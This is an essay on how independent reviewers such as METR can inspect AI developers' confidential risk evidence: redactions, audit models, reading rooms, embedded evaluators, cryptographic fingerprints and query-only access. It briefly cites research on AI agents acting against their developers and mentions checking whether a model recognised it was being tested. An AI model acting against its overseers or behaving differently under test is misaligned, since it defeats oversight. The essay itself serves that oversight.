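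METR's most extensive review ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models. METR also saw forecasts of how a future model would perform, as quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

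Anthropic could decline individual requests, though Brinsa writes that METR got more access than it expected. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

METR's central finding is that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. This estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. A reader with only these figures could reasonably settle on a number well below two, but METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public text.

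METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which expressed less confidence than the public version that the speed-up was below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that calling this roughly two would have informed readers better than calling it less than two.

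That criticism is fair. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either figure, so the public wording described the indicator accurately but gave the wrong impression, much like the 6% success rate in the earlier cyberattack example.

### How METR described the redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, but METR could tell readers about any removals and whether its findings depended significantly on the removed material. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence to avoid speeding up other developers.

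METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said the table and notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although it could not describe some of them clearly without revealing the redacted content. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis matters because a shortage of computing power, for instance, could stop the acceleration. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

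These notes are much more useful than unexplained redactions because readers know which conclusions rest on hidden evidence. But METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team was not unanimous about the speed-up. An honest reviewer can confirm a hidden number, but when the hidden evidence is ambiguous, readers learn only how one group of experts interpreted it, and another group might have disagreed.

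METR worked under different terms when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1. For that evaluation, published on 1 September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It also had ten working days to run a few tests itself. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). METR disclosed this at the top of the page, and readers should look for a similar note whenever a company reports that outsiders have evaluated its model.

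METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had fewer important redactions. METR examined the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers, and wrote a private report for each company. When it released the public report, METR explained that the companies had approved which non-public evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control. It told readers that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions noted in the text. Developers may find it easier to disclose evidence about whether they can control their models than about how fast they are improving them.

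### Other ways to arrange an inspection

METR could review Anthropic only because the company agreed. The table compares this arrangement with those used in other fields, in some of which a public body chooses the reviewer.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer may publish | Who can veto it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Anthropic agrees to the review; METR's donors pay | Internal data, interviews, the private risk report | Conclusions, and whether they depend on redacted evidence | Anthropic, but only for non-public information |
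| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The developer chooses and pays | All materials the auditor reasonably needs | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report | The developer, through redactions |
| Vetted researchers under the DSA | A national regulator approves them; their own funders pay | Data for one approved study | Results, without confidential data | The regulator can refuse access; the platform can object |
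| Reading room for TTIP, 2016 | Voters choose members of parliament; the state pays | The full text, two hours at a time | Almost nothing | The government |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Parliament chooses from the prime minister's nominees; the state pays | Classified material | A report with passages removed | The prime minister |
| Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants | The regulator chooses and pays, then charges the operators | The plant and its records | Inspection reports | The regulator, for security details |
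| Remote queries | Depends on the agreement | Only the answer to a question | The answer | The company, by refusing the question |

### Audits and vetted researchers

An audit required by law does not depend on the company's goodwill, but the auditor may still rely on the company for income. Illinois will let developers choose and pay their auditors. Financial auditing has the same problem, and after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the US Congress created a public board to inspect audit firms. The board's 2023 inspections found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in about 46% of the audits examined. The inspectors pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But 46% is still high for a profession with detailed standards and long experience, and AI auditors don't have either yet.

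The EU's Digital Services Act does not let very large online platforms choose which researchers see their internal data. Under Article 40, a researcher who wants access applies to a national regulator. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can keep the data safe. If the regulator approves her, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to object, either because it does not have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. The researcher must publish her results free of charge.

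There is little experience with this procedure because it has been fully available only since October 2025. The Commission's decision against X concerns a different provision, Article 40(12), which gives researchers access to data already public on a platform, such as posts. According to Diplo's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, X had restricted eligibility, taken too long to review applications, set tight quotas and blocked researchers from collecting data automatically. The Commission decided that platforms may not restrict research through pricing or reject researchers because of their affiliation or location. The €120 million fine also covered X's blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements.

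The duty had applied since 2023, but the Commission did not enforce it until December 2025, even though the data was public. A developer would have much stronger arguments for delaying access to a Model Report. Still, Article 40 would be a good template for AI because the company can object but does not make the decision. The AI Act gives researchers no similar right.

### Reading rooms and parliamentary committees

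In a reading room, outsiders can see a whole document but cannot take it away. In 2016, members of the German parliament could read draft texts of TTIP, a planned trade agreement between the EU and the United States, at the economics ministry. They gave up their phones, could read for two hours at a time, and could take notes but not copy passages. They were not allowed to discuss the contents in public, so the visits could inform their votes but added very little to public debate. Greenpeace leaked 248 pages of the texts that May.

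An expert could use such a room to read the justification for releasing a model, which would take an afternoon. It would be a poor place to study raw evidence, because reading the 500 transcripts from the cyberattack example at ten minutes each would take 42 two-hour visits, and the reader could not search them with her own software.

Parliamentary committees can read secret documents on behalf of voters. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee sees classified material and publishes reports with asterisks in place of the removed passages. But the prime minister decides what to remove and must clear each report before publication. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019. He did not clear it until after the general election in December, and the committee published it only in July 2020.

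Byrne's request to read the unredacted METR report in confidence would test whether a committee can do this with a private company, but Anthropic would have to cooperate. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena the company, which would give it much less choice. Few legislators could interpret data on model training without help, so a committee would need technical advisers who are allowed to read the same documents.

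### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to stronger outside assessment of its models and safety practices. The following month, Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A Japanese news site reported that six people from METR received company computers, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

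An evaluator on site can follow up on things nobody thought to put in a report. She may overhear that a test failed twice before it succeeded, or notice that a team has stopped using a safeguard. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does, because it cannot publish all the relevant information.

Anthropic also writes that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, but that may not be enough to make them independent. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to large companies, so it has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than METR does.

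Hungary has also proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies. If governments chose and paid them, a developer could not end the arrangement after a bad review. The US nuclear regulator already keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. It publishes their inspection reports and generally moves the inspectors after no more than seven years so that they don't become too close to the staff.

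An evaluator can sometimes be frank even when the company pays. From 2010, the Chinese manufacturer Huawei funded a centre in Banbury, England, where staff with British security clearance examined its telecommunications equipment. A board chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published yearly reports. In 2018 and 2019, the board said it could give only limited assurance that the equipment posed no security risk, partly because the centre could not confirm that the source code it had read matched the software running in British networks. Public officials controlled the reports. Huawei had a strong reason to accept the criticism because it needed the centre's approval to keep selling in Britain. AI developers do not currently need an evaluator's approval to sell a model.

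### A fingerprint of the full report

Inspectors of risk reports could face the same difficulty as the Banbury centre, since they need to know that the text they receive is the one the company used when it released the model. A cryptographic fingerprint can confirm this without revealing the text.

A developer would run the finished file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short code. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces a 64-character code. Changing a single letter produces a completely different code. For example, the code for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code.

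For the report on the cyberattack test, the procedure would work as follows:

1. On the day it releases the model, the developer adds a long random number to the end of the full report, computes the code and publishes it in the system card.
2. It stores the report, including the random number, without changing anything.
3. Two years later, an inspector receives the file, computes the code herself and compares it with the published one.

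If the codes match, the developer has not changed the report since release, for example by replacing "18 of the networks" with "8 of the networks". If they differ, she cannot tell whether the change is a falsified result or a corrected spelling mistake, so the developer has to keep the exact file.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if the developer published the whole report except for the name of the program with the unfixed flaw, anyone could insert the name of each well-known remote-login program in turn and compute the code until it matched. With the random number included, they would also have to guess a number with more possible values than they could ever try.

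The developer could disclose one passage at a time if it computed a separate code for each paragraph. It would combine the codes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one code remained, which it would publish. To prove later that a paragraph belonged to a report of 1,024 paragraphs, it would need to reveal only the paragraph, its random number and ten intermediate codes. A court could then check the developer's stated reasons for releasing the model without seeing its plans for the next one.

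No outsider knows whether all the authorities and reviewers have read the same text. Fingerprints would also solve this smaller problem, because METR, the AI Office and a parliamentary committee could compare them without sharing the document. Article 78 requires the Office to delete data it no longer needs, but a fingerprint contains no confidential information, so the Office could keep it and use it years later to check the developer's archived copy.

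A matching fingerprint does not prove that anything in the report is true. If the developer falsely wrote that the model broke into 8 networks and then computed the fingerprint, it would still match. It would also match if the developer had left out a test. The developer could prepare two reports, publish both fingerprints on obscure web pages and later show the inspector whichever report suited it. To prevent this, an authority would need to register one fingerprint for each model on the day of its release. A developer can also publish a fingerprint and then refuse to let anyone read the report.

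### Answers without the data

Sometimes a reviewer does not need to read the evidence. She can send the developer a program that answers one question, such as how many of the 50 networks the model broke into at least once. The developer runs it on the transcripts and returns only the answer, which in this case is 18. She could also ask how many transcripts contain a remark that a network looked artificial.

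The developer could cheat by running a different program. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip, makes this harder. It is designed so that even the machine's owner can't look inside or alter it, and it produces a signed record of which program ran. If the program also computes the fingerprint of the transcripts, the reviewer can check that the developer used the files it committed to earlier. A mathematical technique called a zero-knowledge proof can establish the same thing without special hardware, but it needs a lot of computing power for complicated questions.

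Another technique, secret sharing, lets several developers calculate a total without revealing their own figures to anyone. Suppose three companies had 4, 7 and 1 serious incidents. Each splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The company with four incidents might use 10, −9 and 3. Each company then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the result. The results might be 14, −3 and 1, which add up to the correct total of 12. With so few companies, though, the one with four incidents can work out that the others had eight between them.

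These methods work best for questions that someone can state exactly in advance. A reviewer could search for signs that the model recognised its tests only if she already suspected that it had. A program also cannot easily judge whether the developer's reasons for accepting a risk are good. And the company has to limit the questions, because someone who asked about all 500 transcripts and then about 499 of them could work out what was in the last one.

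### Does inspection only move the trust elsewhere?

A reviewer that depends on a company for access may avoid offending it. To limit this risk, METR says it accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months (METR's *Updates*), so it could survive without any one company's cooperation. However, it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it assesses.

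METR's conclusions are better evidence of its independence than its finances are. It criticised Anthropic's February report in May, and Anthropic gave it far more access in August. What METR saw also seems to have changed its mind. METR researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

But this record comes from companies that chose to give METR access. A developer with something to hide can decline, and then there will be no critical review for outsiders to read. Someone other than the managers under review could decide whether to have one. For example, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, could request an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when thezvi wrote about it. A law requiring outside review would be more reliable,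 since it would also cover developers that have no such trust.

Confidentiality agreements are a more serious problem, because they can prevent a reviewer from reporting what she found. Under METR's autumn terms, a reviewer of the cyberattack test could have written that the system card understated the risk of repeated attacks, but the developer could have removed the 36% figure. Readers would then not have known how misleading the card was. Reviewers should therefore have at least METR's right to say that a finding depends on redacted evidence. They should also be free to give the full evidence to an authority already bound by confidentiality. METR has a small contract to advise the AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, but its agreements with developers presumably prevent it from sharing their secrets with the Office.

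There are also too few qualified reviewers. METR's autumn review took roughly half a year of one person's work and covered one question at one company. At that rate, studying five such questions at five companies twice a year would take about 26 full-time reviewers, and METR lists 27 technical staff. Later reviews should go faster, and AI can do much of the data analysis. But new reviewers need years of experience with frontier models, and the companies where people can get that experience usually want to keep them.

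Each additional reviewer gives thieves another target. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels and, at the strictest, refers to unreleased models only by codename. Attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. METR (2026) believes they reached no sensitive information but considered both incidents near misses. Having evaluators work only on the company's own computers, as Anthropic now does with METR's team, leaves fewer places from which information could be stolen.

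The most serious objection is that the public still has to trust someone. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that if evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell whether they investigated well, and companies can get away with hiring friendly ones. She accepts that readers must trust evaluators not to lie, but wants them to see enough evidence to form their own view on difficult scientific questions. METR's November report falls short of that standard, mainly because of Anthropic's redactions.

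Even so, trusting an outsider is better than trusting the developer if the outsider has less to gain from a favourable result. Letting a second reviewer examine the same files would help more, especially when the evidence is as ambiguous as METR found it. The two reviewers could disclose that they disagreed without publishing any secrets.
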